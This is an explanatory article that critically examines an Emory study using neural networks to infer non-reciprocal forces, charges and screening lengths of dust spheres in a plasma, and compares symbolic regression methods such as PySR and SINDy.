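In Emory News, Nemenman applied the figure of more than 99% accuracy to the non-reciprocal forces between particles, as the team did in the abstract of its September 2024 preprint. Yu and Burton were more exact in a March 2023 conference abstract, where they wrote that the model accounted for 99% of "the variance when predicting the acceleration".

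R² compares squared quantities, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 10%, not 1%. It also measures the error in the total acceleration, averaged over 80 milliseconds, and most of that acceleration may not come from the other particles.

The sphere that circles at a radius of 3 millimetres accelerates at 0.47 metres per second squared. An error of 9% in that figure is about 0.04, which is as large as the acceleration that two of the largest spheres give each other when they are half a millimetre apart. If the pair forces were always that small and unrelated to the other forces, they would contribute only (0.04/0.47)², or 0.7%, of the sum of squares, and a model that left them out would still score about 0.993. Real spheres have several neighbours and sometimes come closer than half a millimetre, so the pair forces should affect the real scores more than this. Training the published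 code without its pair network would show how much more.

The pair force also becomes harder to infer as the spheres get farther apart. Yu and colleagues write that their model can infer it only when the spheres are less than 1.2 millimetres apart. At that distance, with a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, two of the largest spheres, each carrying 10,000 surplus electrons, accelerate each other by only about 0.002 metres per second squared, so an error as large as the pair force would barely affect the total force on either sphere.

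Errors in different parts of the model can also cancel. Suppose the electrical trap accelerates a sphere inward at 0.50 metres per second squared while neighbouring spheres accelerate it outward at 0.06, for a net inward acceleration of 0.44. A model that gives 0.53 for the trap and 0.09 for the neighbours gets the same total, although its pair force is 50% too large. If neighbours usually push on the sphere in the same way when it is in that part of the chamber, the held-back segments will contain the same pattern, and the test won't reveal the error.

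Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high R² doesn't necessarily mean that each component is correct. They offer the masses as evidence that the components are correct.

### Weighing each sphere twice

The first estimate of a sphere's mass comes from its drag coefficient, through Epstein's law, γ = 12.2 P/d, which the team hadn't built into the network. Suppose the network finds γ = 0.95 for one of the largest spheres in a run at 1 pascal. The law gives a diameter of 12.2/0.95 = 12.84 micrometres. A solid sphere of that diameter, with the plastic's density of 1,510 kilograms per cubic metre, has a mass of 1.67 nanograms.

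This estimate is very sensitive to errors because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. If the network's drag coefficient were 5% too low, the diameter would come out as 13.5 micrometres and the mass as 1.95 nanograms, which is 17% too high. A coefficient 5% too high would make the mass 14% too low. A 5% error in the pressure reading would shift every mass in the run by about 15%.

That sensitivity makes the mass a demanding test of the drag network. In the example of the circling sphere, drag contributes only about 0.04 of the 0.47 metres per second squared. A 5% error in drag, about 0.002, would lower R² by only about 0.00001 but would be much easier to notice in the mass.

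The second estimate comes from the pair forces. Theory predicts that two spheres at the same height push on each other equally, so the lighter one should accelerate more, in inverse proportion to its mass. In the 15-particle run, Yu and colleagues compared the acceleration curves of two different spheres at the same height. The curves matched when they multiplied the heavier sphere's acceleration by 2.6, which implies that it is 2.6 times as massive as the lighter one. The network could have given the spheres curves of different shapes, because their labels differ, so the fact that one factor was enough to match them is evidence that the forces are equal at equal height.

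The drag network's output has to be consistent with this ratio. A sphere with 2.6 times the mass is 1.375 times as wide, so its drag coefficient should be lower by the same factor.

The team obtained each sphere's mass by fitting the screened Coulomb formula to all the pair forces in a run at once. They evaluated the forces at one common height and at distances from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. Each sphere had an adjustable mass, charge and screening parameter, and the screening length for a pair was the geometric mean of the two spheres' screening parameters. In the 15-particle run, they fitted 210 force curves with 45 adjustable numbers.

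#### Why the fit needs a known mass

The fit alone can't determine the masses and charges, because the acceleration of sphere 1 depends on q₁q₂/m₁. If every mass were a quarter as large and every charge half as large, all the accelerations would stay the same. A sphere of 1.65 nanograms with 10,000 surplus electrons would be indistinguishable from one of 0.41 nanograms with 5,000, if its neighbours changed in the same way.

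Yu and colleagues set the average mass of the spheres labelled 12.8 micrometres to 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure. This fixes the overall scale of the masses inferred from pair forces, while the fit determines how they differ from sphere to sphere. The masses inferred from drag don't use this calibration, so for the largest spheres, comparing the two sets of masses partly checks Epstein's law and the pressure reading against the manufacturer's label. The smaller spheres test the pair network better because the calibration didn't use their labels. The manufacturer's diameters imply masses of about 0.66 nanograms for the 9.46-micrometre spheres and about 0.40 nanograms for the 8.00-micrometre spheres.

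#### What the agreement establishes

Yu and colleagues report excellent agreement between the drag and pair-force masses for the 65 spheres in the five runs. This agreement would be hard to explain if the networks had divided the total force arbitrarily. The drag network uses only a sphere's label, while the pair network compares how two spheres respond to each other. If the drag network had absorbed part of the environmental force, for example, the drag masses would probably have been wrong, and there would be no reason for the pair-force masses to be wrong by the same amount.

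Comparing the masses also can't reveal an error that affects both members of a pair equally, because the masses come from the ratio of the pair's two accelerations, while the charges come from the size of the force. If every pair force were 50% too large, the masses would stay the same, but every charge would be 22% too high. If the error grew with the size of the spheres, the masses would still be unchanged, but the charge would appear to grow with size in the wrong way. Agreement between the masses therefore doesn't by itself show that the charges are right, although Yu and colleagues argue that it suggests they are.

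Using one height for the whole fit is also a problem because some spheres may rarely or never have reached it. In the 15-particle run, the smallest spheres hovered almost 0.4 millimetres above the largest, and the common height lay between them. The spheres in that run bobbed with a standard deviation of 0.12 millimetres, so both groups would sometimes have reached it. In the 18-particle run, the standard deviation was only 0.033 millimetres. Unless the spheres' mean heights were much closer together in that run, the network would have had to extrapolate for some of them. Neither the test on held-back segments nor the spread among the ten copies would reliably reveal an error in that extrapolation. This matters because the 18-particle run also produced the largest departure from the usual theory of charging.

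### Using the vertical motion

The networks were trained to reproduce only the spheres' horizontal accelerations. Yu's thesis adds a check that uses their vertical motion. The spheres bob up and down at a frequency ω that depends on the vertical electric field.

At a sphere's mean height, the upward electric push equals its weight:

qE = mg.

The bobbing frequency depends on how quickly the push weakens as the sphere rises:

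mω² = −d(qE)/dz.

For a sphere that bobs 25 times a second, these equations imply that the push falls by about a quarter of the sphere's weight over a tenth of a millimetre. Yu measured the frequencies from the recordings and took the masses, and the charges at different heights, from the model. The two equations then give the field and its slope at each sphere's mean height.

The spheres hover at different heights, so their field values show how the field changes with height in the sheath. The slope calculated for each sphere should agree with the field values of its neighbours above and below. Yu found that it did, and took this as strong evidence that the model had captured real physics.

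This check can detect some errors that don't show up in the masses. If the model overestimated the large spheres' charge, it would underestimate the field at the low heights where they hover. The field would then change from sphere to sphere at a rate that didn't match the slopes. An error that raised every charge by the same percentage would still go undetected, because it would lower the field and its slope in the same proportion. For these fits, Yu included a sphere at a given height only if that height lay between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sphere's own heights, which avoids most of the extrapolation. Yu estimates that using different spheres at different heights could cause errors of up to 5% in the charge.

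### A simulated plasma with known answers

A simulation can test the size of the inferred forces directly, because the physicists know the true forces. Yu and colleagues simulated 15 spheres with diameters scattered around 10 micrometres, in a slightly asymmetric trap with a swirling force. They gave each sphere a charge proportional to its diameter, as OML theory predicts, and a wake of positive charge below it. They adjusted the simulation so that the motion resembled that in the experiments, added random errors of 5 micrometres to the positions, and trained the model on the result.

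The model's R² was 0.9989. The table compares the other results with the values in the simulation. The exponent p is defined by charge ∝ massᵖ. If charge is proportional to diameter, p = 1/3, because mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter.

| Quantity | In the simulation | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Known at every distance | Within 10% |
| Exponent p | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Charge | Known for every sphere | 5–10% too low |
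| Screening length | 0.80 mm for all pairs | 0.48–0.52 mm |

The inferred masses also agreed well with the true ones, whether they came from drag or from the pair forces. The inferred p was close to the true value. For two spheres whose masses differ by a factor of three, exponents of 0.31 and 0.33 give charge ratios that differ by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce a large departure from the usual charging theory when none exists. The inferred charges were all too low by a similar amount, and the error bars on the real data don't include this kind of bias.

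The fitted screening length is much too short, mainly because the formula used to describe the force leaves out the wake. The pair network's force itself is within 10% of the truth. When two spheres are close together, the repulsion between their own charges dominates. Further apart, each wake partly cancels the charge of the sphere above it, so the force falls faster with distance than it would from screening alone. The formula can reproduce this only with a shorter screening length. Even so, the fitted value varied by only about 8% between small and large spheres, compared with almost a factor of three in the real experiment. Yu and colleagues therefore conclude that the variation in the experiment is not an artefact of the method.

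That conclusion is reasonable for the kind of wake they simulated. Every simulated wake had half the charge of its sphere and sat at the same distance below it, whatever the sphere's size. In a real plasma, that fraction and distance could both change with the sphere's size. The fitted screening length could then vary from pair to pair even if the plasma screened all the spheres in the same way. The simulation doesn't test this case, so it can't show whether a variation in the fitted length comes from the screening or from the wakes.

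The simulated forces also satisfied the model's assumptions. They acted between pairs, their horizontal parts pointed along the line between the spheres, and drag was proportional to velocity. A real plasma may not satisfy all of these assumptions. In their March 2023 abstract, Yu and Burton reported that the model fails in some regimes where the force between two particles depends on others nearby.

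The simulated measurements were probably more accurate than the real ones, too. If the tracking was about as precise as Yu and colleagues estimated for the 2022 setup, the simulation's 5-micrometre error is realistic for the horizontal positions but only about a third of the real error in the heights, which also affect the pair force. The description of the simulation mentions only random errors, not the drift and pixel distortions that the group simulated in 2022.

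The R² scores also suggest that the real runs contained something missing from the simulation. The simulation's score of 0.9989 corresponds to a typical error of 3.3%, compared with 6–9% in the experiments. Random tracking errors of 5 micrometres would add only about 0.005 metres per second squared to the averaged acceleration, much less than the error of about 0.04 in the circling-sphere example. By a rough calculation, ordinary thermal kicks from the gas would add even less. The rest could come from tracking errors that are less random, fluctuations in the plasma or forces that the model can't represent, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

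### Were there additional experiments?

ScienceDaily wrote that the team had confirmed its findings through "additional experiments", whereas Emory News had said only that the researchers verified them "through experiments".

The paper's checks don't include a separate confirming experiment. Yu and colleagues obtained the R² scores and both sets of masses from the same five runs they used to train the model, and their other test was a computer simulation. Yu's check of the vertical field also used existing recordings. The group's separate experiment with a magnet tested only the 2022 model of a single sphere, not the force between two spheres.

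## Comparing the inferred charge and screening with theory

The unequal forces between spheres at different heights confirmed a prediction of plasma theory. The way charge grows with sphere size did not fit the theory, and neither did the way the force's range depends on size. These two results also rely on the screened Coulomb formula, which leaves more room for error.

### Unequal forces

As predicted, Yu and colleagues found that spheres at the same height exerted equal forces on each other, that one sphere pushed up to twice as hard as the other when their heights differed by 0.15 millimetres, and that the lower sphere was attracted to the upper one when the difference was 0.30 millimetres.

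Nemenman told Emory News that some physicists had expected the forces to be unequal, and that the new part was "a precise approximation" for those forces. Precise measurements already existed for one arrangement, two particles floating one above the other. *Structure and Dynamics of Dust Clusters* (Carstensen, 2013), a doctoral thesis from Kiel University, describes how to shake such a pair by varying the electrode's voltage and record both the size and the timing of the particles' response. This showed how unequal the two forces were and that the lower particle loses part of its charge in the upper one's wake. Emory's measurement is broader, covering horizontal forces at many distances and heights between spheres of different sizes.

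In the network's results, the force between two small spheres half a millimetre apart more than doubles as they sink side by side 0.2 millimetres deeper into the sheath. Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to growing charge, which earlier experiments in sheaths had also found. If the screening stayed the same, each sphere's charge would have to rise by a factor of about 1.4, because the force depends on the product of the two charges.

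### Why charge should be proportional to diameter

OML theory starts from the path of a single ion. A negative sphere bends the paths of passing ions toward itself, so it catches some that would otherwise have missed. Conservation of energy and angular momentum determine which ones. An ion with speed v and mass mᵢ hits a sphere of diameter d if its undisturbed path would have passed within a distance

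b = (d/2) √(1 − 2eV/mᵢv²)

of the centre. Here V is the electric potential of the sphere's surface relative to the plasma, which is negative, so b is larger than the sphere's radius.

Averaging over the speeds of ions in a gas at temperature Tᵢ gives the ion current. The electron current is smaller than it would be for an uncharged sphere, because only the fastest electrons can overcome the repulsion. Both currents are proportional to the sphere's surface area, πd², so the area cancels when they balance:

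nₑ √(Tₑ/mₑ) exp(eV/kTₑ) = nᵢ √(Tᵢ/mᵢ) (1 − eV/kTᵢ),

where nₑ and nᵢ are the densities of electrons and ions and mₑ is the electron's mass. The diameter no longer appears, so small and large spheres in the same plasma settle at the same potential. A sphere much smaller than the screening length acts as a simple capacitor, with charge

q = 2πε₀dV.

(The preprint by Yu and colleagues swaps q and V in this relation.) If V is the same for all the spheres, charge is proportional to diameter. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so charge should grow as m^(1/3).

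With equal densities and the temperatures that Yu and colleagues report, the balance equation gives V between about −2.9 and −5.3 volts. A 12.8-micrometre sphere would carry 13,000 to 24,000 surplus electrons at those potentials, which agrees reasonably well, for such a simple theory, with the roughly 10,000 reported for the spheres in the experiment.

Theoretical predictions of the absolute charge differ by similar amounts. Kersten (2008), in *Micro-Particles as Electrostatic Probes for Plasma Sheath Diagnostics*, estimated 25,500 surplus electrons for a 12.5-micrometre grain in argon at 8 pascals. OML theory gave a maximum of 32,600, and a model that includes collisions gave 19,700.

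Two of OML theory's assumptions fail in the sheath. The sheath contains fewer electrons than ions, and the ions stream in one direction instead of moving randomly. A 2012 conference abstract, *Dust particle charge and screening in the collisional RF plasma sheath*, gives these as the reasons why the charges OML predicts there differ significantly from the real ones.

However, neither the loss of electrons nor the streaming of ions changes how charge depends on size at a given height. Having fewer electrons reduces the electron current to every sphere by the same proportion. The target area for streaming ions, πb², is still proportional to d². Spheres at the same height should therefore still have equal potentials, even if the theory gives the wrong value for that potential. The Emory comparison tests this prediction, and a failure would be harder to explain away than a wrong absolute charge.

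### The measured exponents

Yu and colleagues found that charge scaled with mass as q ∝ mᵖ, with p between 0.30 and 0.80 across the five runs. Because a sphere's mass is proportional to the cube of its diameter, charge grew with diameter as d^0.9 to d^2.4. OML theory predicts that charge is proportional to diameter, so a 12.8-micrometre sphere should carry 1.6 times the charge of an 8.00-micrometre one. The exponents they found give ratios from 1.5 to 3.1.

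The low end of this range is consistent with the theory. The exponent of 0.30 comes from the 15-particle run, and in the simulation the method returned 0.31 when the true value was 0.33. The evidence against the theory comes from the runs at higher pressure, especially the 18-particle run, which gave an exponent of 0.80. That run included five spheres labelled 9.46 micrometres. In theory, a 12.8-micrometre sphere should have 1.35 times the charge of one of these, but the fitted exponent gives 2.1 times. The 5–10% errors in charge found in the simulation are too small to explain a discrepancy of more than 50%, especially since they were similar for all the spheres.

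Mass calibration is unlikely to be responsible either. Carstensen found that a sphere of the same plastic seemed to lose about 10% of its mass over ten hours in a plasma, probably because water escaped. If the Emory spheres had lost that much, the manufacturer's mass would be too high and all the charges about 5% too high, but the exponent would hardly change.

#### The trend with pressure

Yu and colleagues report that the exponent increased steadily with gas pressure. The trend comes from five runs at only three pressures: one at 0.75 pascals, three at 1.00 and one at 1.20. The runs also differed in the number of spheres and other plasma conditions, so five runs can't show that pressure was the cause.

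The spheres bobbed less at higher pressure, with a standard deviation in height of 0.12 millimetres at the lowest pressure, 0.06 to 0.10 at the middle one and 0.033 at the highest. Without this bobbing, the network cannot separate size from height, so the quality of the measurement may have changed along with the plasma. The 9-particle and 10-particle runs count against this explanation, because both were at 1.00 pascal and gave the same exponent even though the spheres bobbed much more in one than in the other.

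Nemenman said in Emory News that the growth of charge with size "depends on the density and temperature of the plasma". He did not mention pressure, which is the variable in the published trend. The two accounts may be compatible, because changing the gas pressure usually changes both density and temperature, but the five runs don't show which property matters. In OML theory, density and temperature alter the potential of all the spheres equally and leave the exponent at one third. If they do change the exponent, the theory must be missing some process that depends on size.

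#### Collisions between ions and gas atoms

Collisions between ions and gas atoms, the natural explanation for an effect of gas pressure, should push the exponent below one third, but the measured exponents rise well above it. An ion that hits a gas atom near a sphere can lose so much energy that it can no longer escape, and it then falls onto the sphere and cancels some of the negative charge. Yu and colleagues point out that this should happen more around large spheres, because they capture ions from further away. Collisions should therefore reduce the charge of large spheres the most, which would lower the exponent.

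Ion collisions should also be rare at these pressures. Carstensen gives a distance of about 1 millimetre between collisions for argon ions at 4 pascals. At 1.20 pascals the distance would be more than 3 millimetres, several times the fitted screening length. Yu and colleagues write that the origin of the discrepancy "remains unclear" and call for better theories of charging in sheaths.

### Earlier measurements of charge in sheaths

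Experimenters had known for many years that a particle's charge in a sheath is often not proportional to its radius. Emory News nevertheless presented the result as a correction to a longstanding theory that the two are exactly proportional. Carstensen recounts that Tomme and colleagues worked out the charge of plastic spheres between 2 and 14 micrometres wide from the heights at which the spheres floated. The charge grew almost in proportion to the square of the diameter, which corresponds to p = 0.67, well within Emory's range.

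Carstensen's thesis also reprints a 2010 paper by Jan Carstensen, Franko Greiner and Alexander Piel, which Yu and colleagues cite for the screening length. The three physicists floated two identical spheres in argon at 4 pascals and measured their charge and screening length in two ways. They first filmed the pair's small natural vibrations for 3,000 seconds and calculated both quantities from the vibration frequencies. They then spun the upper electrode, which dragged the gas and the pair around with it. The spheres moved apart as the pair turned faster, and the physicists calculated the charge and screening length again from how the separation grew with speed. They did this for two sizes of sphere.

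| Quantity | Method | 12-micrometre spheres | 20-micrometre spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge (surplus electrons) | Vibration | 20,600 ± 3,100 | 57,500 ± 13,700 |
| Charge (surplus electrons) | Rotation | 19,500 ± 1,800 | 60,300 ± 8,300 |
| Screening length (mm) | Vibration | 0.49 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.42 |
| Screening length (mm) | Rotation | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.60 ± 0.16 |

The larger spheres were 1.67 times as wide but carried about three times the charge. The central values give a p of 0.67 by vibration and 0.74 by rotation. (In the main text of the thesis, Carstensen describes the larger spheres as acrylic and 21.8 micrometres in diameter, which would lower both exponents by about 0.1.) Carstensen, Greiner and Piel noted the conflict with OML theory in a conference paper on the same measurements, *Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length*, and wrote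 that the reason was "not fully understood".

#### The effect of height

By 2013, Carstensen had a plausible explanation: larger spheres float lower, where the plasma is different. Ions speed up as they fall through the sheath, and a sphere is less likely to collect faster ions. For an ion entering the sheath at a typical speed, √(kTₑ/mᵢ), and a sphere at −2.5kTₑ/e, the formula for b gives a collection area six times the sphere's cross-section. If the ion moves twice as fast, that area shrinks to 2.25 times the cross-section. The flow of ions through each square millimetre stays about the same as they accelerate, so the ion current to the sphere falls by more than 60% and the sphere becomes more negative.

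Electrons also become scarcer toward the electrode, which makes a sphere less negative. Douglass and colleagues modelled both effects and found that a sphere's potential is most negative at an intermediate height. According to Carstensen, this reconciles experiments that had seemed to conflict. Above that height, spheres that float lower carry more negative charge, as the Kiel measurements and those of Tomme and colleagues suggest. But Beckers and colleagues mounted their whole apparatus on a centrifuge to push a particle deeper into the sheath, and found that it became less negative. Their particle may have been below that height.

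Carstensen found support for the model by tracking an acrylic sphere as the plasma slowly wore it away. Over 18 hours its radius shrank from 10.8 micrometres to less than 1, and it rose through the sheath as it became lighter. The frequency of its vertical oscillation gave the strength of the electrical trap at each height. The strength peaked partway up, as the model predicts. This is indirect evidence about the charge, because the strength of the trap also depends on the electric field.

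#### What the comparison at one height adds

The earlier measurements compared small spheres at one height with large spheres at another, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of height. The most important difference in Yu and colleagues' work is that they used the network to compare all the spheres at the same height. If they are right, charge grows faster than diameter even when the surrounding plasma is the same, so differences in height don't explain the faster growth.

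However, the network may have had to extrapolate to that height for the largest spheres in the 18-particle run, and it could then have given them the charge they have in the lower region where they float. This error could be large, since Emory's own measurement found that the charge of the small spheres rose by a factor of about 1.4 over 0.2 millimetres. Explaining the 18-particle run requires an excess by a factor of about 1.5 in the charge of its largest spheres compared with the 9.46-micrometre ones. If those two groups floated about 0.2 millimetres apart, the error would have the right sign and could account for most of the excess.

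One could check this with the published trajectories by repeating the fit using only heights that each sphere visited, or by leaving out the spheres that never came near the common height. Either test would show whether the exponent is still 0.80. A new experiment with the same spheres at several pressures would test the trend more directly.

#### Surface effects and the magnet

Some other departures from OML theory would change the charge but probably not the exponent. The theory assumes that every electron that reaches a sphere sticks to it. *The sticking machine*, a 2022 conference abstract by Mengel and Greiner, notes that quantum-mechanical calculations hint at much less sticking on insulating surfaces, and proposes to measure it with particles floating in a sheath. Imperfect sticking would make a sphere less negative, but it should affect every size in the same way because the Emory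 spheres were all made of the same plastic.

The simple theory also leaves out the magnetic field produced by the magnet inside Emory's electrode. At 0.04 tesla, electrons in this plasma spiral with a radius of roughly 0.1 millimetres, more than ten times the radius of any sphere, so the field should have little direct effect on how charge depends on size. All five runs used the magnet, so its presence alone can't explain why their exponents differ.

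### The size-dependent screening length

To fit the inferred forces well, Yu and colleagues had to let the screening length vary from pair to pair, although the standard formula implies a single length for all spheres at the same height. The fitted length was almost three times as great for large spheres as for small ones.

For two charges 1 millimetre apart, increasing the screening length from 0.4 to 1.2 millimetres raises the force from 29% to 80% of its vacuum value. The longest screening lengths are the least certain because, according to Yu and colleagues, the fit can't determine lengths above 1.2 millimetres.

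#### How a wake can change the fitted length

Yu and colleagues attribute the variation to ion wakes, which weaken the force at long range and so shorten the fitted length, as the wakes did in the simulation. They do not conclude that the plasma itself screens large spheres differently.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the true screening length is 1.5 millimetres and each sphere has a point-like wake 0.3 millimetres below it. If we match the screened Coulomb formula to the force at 0.3 and 1.2 millimetres, the ends of the range Yu and colleagues used, we get the following values.

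| Wake's charge, as a share of the sphere's | Fitted screening length | Fitted charge, compared with the true charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 mm | 100% |
| 25% | 1.0 mm | 96% |
| 50% | 0.73 mm | 93% |
| 75% | 0.51 mm | 91% |

Differences between wakes can thus make the fitted length vary threefold while the plasma's own screening stays the same. The differences would have to be large, though, such as no wake for one pair and a 75% wake for another. Larger spheres would also need wakes that are weaker relative to their charge, since the fitted length increases with size. The Emory experiment didn't measure the wakes separately, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

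The fitted charge changes much less than the fitted length. This supports Yu and colleagues, who argue that wakes can't account for the unexpected exponents because the charge depends mainly on the force at short distances, where a wake matters least. In the example, the strongest wake lowers the fitted charge by only 9%, while the excess in the 18-particle run is more than 50%.

Emory News reported that the new method had shown that the drop in force with distance depends on particle size. That is a fair description of the inferred force, but it does not mean that the plasma's screening length depends on particle size, because the fitted value combines the effects of screening and wakes.

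#### Was the increase already known?

Yu and colleagues write that experiments on vibrating particles had already reported that screening length increases with particle size, and they cite the 2010 Kiel paper. That paper is weak evidence for the claim. Its central value for the screening length rose from 0.49 to 0.86 millimetres in the vibration measurements but fell from 0.68 to 0.60 when the physicists spun the same kinds of pairs. The error ranges overlap in both cases. Carstensen, Greiner and Piel estimated that errors in the vibration frequencies grow about tenfold when one calculates the screening length from them. They attributed the disagreement between the methods to this uncertainty and didn't present the increase as a finding.

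Even if the screening length in the Kiel data did increase with sphere size, the spheres' different heights could have caused it. The physicists estimated the ion density from the spheres' vertical oscillation and found fewer ions where the larger spheres floated, which means weaker screening there. Their estimates of the screening length were 0.49–0.60 millimetres for the smaller spheres and 0.57–0.71 for the larger ones, an increase of less than 20%. Emory found an almost threefold variation at a single height, which is a much stronger result.

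The two groups also disagree about which particles are mainly responsible for the screening. Yu and colleagues attribute it mainly to electrons, which would give a length of 1–2 millimetres, and they use wakes to explain why the fitted lengths are mostly shorter. Carstensen and coauthors calculated that even fast ions screen more strongly than electrons, because the ions are much more numerous. Their estimates agree with the measured lengths without wakes. If they are right, the short lengths in Emory's experiment may be largely due to ordinary screening by ions. That would still not explain the variation with sphere size, because spheres at the same height are surrounded by the same ions.

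## Searching for an equation instead: symbolic regression

Yu and colleagues at Emory got their charges and screening lengths from a formula that people had chosen, the screened Coulomb formula. When they fitted it to the network's force between two spheres at the same height, they saw clear "systematic error", meaning that the formula missed the network's values in a regular pattern and not at random. They expected this because the formula leaves out the ion wakes.

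In the earlier example of two level spheres with a true screening length of 1.5 millimetres, wakes that each have half their sphere's charge would make the fitted formula overestimate the force by about 14% at 0.6 millimetres.

Yu and colleagues write that no compact and precise formula exists for the forces between dust particles. Symbolic regression uses a computer to look for an explicit formula that fits the data, either by building formulas from basic pieces such as +, × and exp (evolutionary search) or by starting with a list of candidate terms and deleting most of them (sparse regression).

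### Evolutionary search

Scientists long did this kind of search by hand. Kepler found the third law of planetary motion by looking for patterns in decades of observations, and Planck's radiation law began as a formula fitted to data. In the 1970s, the program BACON began to automate the search on idealized data, and later programs such as Eureqa made it practical for noisy measurements. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that many recent studies use.

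PySR stores each formula as a tree. In A/ρ², the division is at the top, with A on one branch and ρ × ρ on the other. This tree has five nodes (A, two ρs, × and ÷), and the number of nodes is PySR's standard measure of complexity. The screened Coulomb formula has 14 nodes. Ten different symbols can form 10¹⁴ strings of 14. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to test one by one, especially as each can contain constants of any value.

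The program therefore breeds formulas instead of listing them. It starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It picks a few from one population, compares how well they fit the data, and usually selects the best. It then changes a copy of that formula at random, for example by turning a + into a × or by swapping part of it with part of another formula. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which helps stop an early success from taking over the population.

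PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants only occasionally, after many such changes, because a useless formula can become a good one with further changes. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero and would disappear if the program simplified it at once, but one more change can turn it into x·x − x·y. The populations also exchange formulas from time to time.

The search returns a list of the most accurate formulas, one for each level of complexity. Choosing the most accurate formula overall tends to favour long ones that fit the noise, so a common rule is to choose the formula where the error drops most for each added node. Someone still has to judge whether that formula makes physical sense.

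### Sparse regression

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a much faster method, the sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy). It assumes that the right equation contains only a few terms from a list that the user writes in advance. The steps are:

1. Record the state of the system at many moments, and calculate how fast each quantity is changing.
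2. Write a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy, and calculate the value of each term at every moment.
3. Use least squares to find a coefficient for every term, so that the weighted sum of the terms matches the rates of change as closely as possible.
4. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero.
5. Refit the remaining terms, and repeat the deletion and refitting until the list stops changing.

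An example shows why refitting matters. Suppose a quantity changes at a rate of 2x, but measurement errors give rates of 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 7.9 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. With x and x² in the library, least squares gives 2.047x − 0.016x². A threshold of 0.1 removes the x² term. Refitting with x alone gives 1.993x, which is closer to 2x because the x² term no longer distorts the coefficient.

The user has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, false terms stay in the equation, and if it is too high, real terms with small coefficients are deleted. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing the equations from different thresholds on data not used in the fit, and stopping where extra terms no longer improve the accuracy much.

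SINDy is fast because its unknown numbers only multiply fixed terms, which makes each fit a simple linear problem. This restriction is a drawback for forces in a plasma, because SINDy can find the A in A exp(−ρ/0.5) but not the screening length, 0.5. If nobody knows that length, the library has to include a separate version of the term for every length that might be right.

The method can work very well with a suitable library. Brunton and colleagues tested it on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection that behaves chaotically. They gave SINDy more than fifty candidate terms for each of the three equations. It selected the seven correct terms and found their coefficients to within 0.03%.

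Another of their tests showed how incomplete data can mislead SINDy. They simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which settles into a regular pattern of swirls. When the data included the period before the flow settled, SINDy found the correct terms, such as xz. When the data covered only the settled flow, it found cubic terms instead. In the settled flow, z always equals x² + y², so xz and x(x² + y²) are equal throughout the data and SINDy can't tell which is correct. Emory's physicists needed irregular motion for much the same reason.

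### Sparse regression on a simulated dusty plasma

Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, applied SINDy to dusty plasma, as far as they know for the first time. They simulated two identical particles that repelled each other with a screened Coulomb force. They took the values for the plasma from Plasmakristall-4, a dusty plasma experiment on the International Space Station. If r is the distance between the particles in screening lengths and v is its rate of change, the true equations are

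dr/dt = v and dv/dt = A(e⁻ʳ/r + e⁻ʳ/r²),

where A is a known constant. The physicists simulated 200 trajectories with random starting distances and speeds, and added random errors to the data. They used 150 trajectories for training and 50 for testing.

The physicists gave SINDy a library of ten terms: r, v, e⁻ʳ/rⁿ and e⁻ᵛ/vⁿ, with n running from 1 to 4. The library contained every term SINDy needed. The physicists included the e⁻ᵛ terms, which make no physical sense, to see whether SINDy would reject them.

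They compared the ordinary form of SINDy, which differentiates the noisy data, with the weak form, which integrates over time windows as Emory's training did. The table shows the result from each for dv/dt when the errors were a tenth of a screening length. The coefficients are multiples of A.

| | e⁻ʳ/r | e⁻ʳ/r² | False terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | 1 | 1 | None |
| Ordinary form | 0.586 | Missing | 0.017v |
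| Weak form | 0.967 | 0.962 | None |
| Weak form, another fit | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.073e⁻ʳ/r³ |

The ordinary form produced an equation with a false velocity term, and the rest of the equation gives only 29% of the true force at a distance of one screening length. A higher threshold removed the velocity term, but the equation was still far from correct. The weak form recovered both correct terms with errors below 4%, although some of its fits also kept a small false term. Its results vary because it picks its time windows at random.

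The test used realistic position errors: a tenth of a screening length is about 7 micrometres in Plasmakristall-4, or half a camera pixel. Howe and colleagues found that the weak form could generally recover the true equation with errors up to twice as large. In Emory's experiment, tracking errors of 5 micrometres would be only about 1% of the fitted screening lengths, so random position errors are unlikely to be the main obstacle to using SINDy there.

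#### Accurate predictions from the wrong equation

The false term in the last row of the table barely affects the force. At one screening length, the equation containing it gives 98% of the true force, while the equation with only the correct terms gives 96%. The candidate terms are so similar in shape that a little too much of one can make up for too little of another. Howe and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend libraries whose terms differ more from one another.

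They also checked whether prediction error could identify the best equation. For one hundred equations from the weak form, they compared the error in the coefficients with the error in predicting rates of change in the test trajectories. They found no correlation (r² of about 10⁻¹⁰). This matters because prediction error is the obvious way to choose an equation in a real experiment, where nobody knows the true coefficients.

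Two features of the test limit this result. All hundred equations came from a single threshold, at which badly wrong equations were rare, so the test mostly compared good coefficients with slightly better ones. The physicists also calculated the rates of change in the test trajectories by finite differences. If those trajectories contained the same errors as the training data, the noise would have hidden small differences between equations. Emory's R² scores avoid the second problem because the team used the weak form for testing too.

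#### What a real experiment would add

Howe and colleagues list three main limits of their study: it covers only two particles, the force between them is the same in every direction, and that force is always reciprocal. All of the data also came from a simulation. They credit Emory's network with handling non-reciprocal forces, but they consider their own approach faster and easier to interpret.

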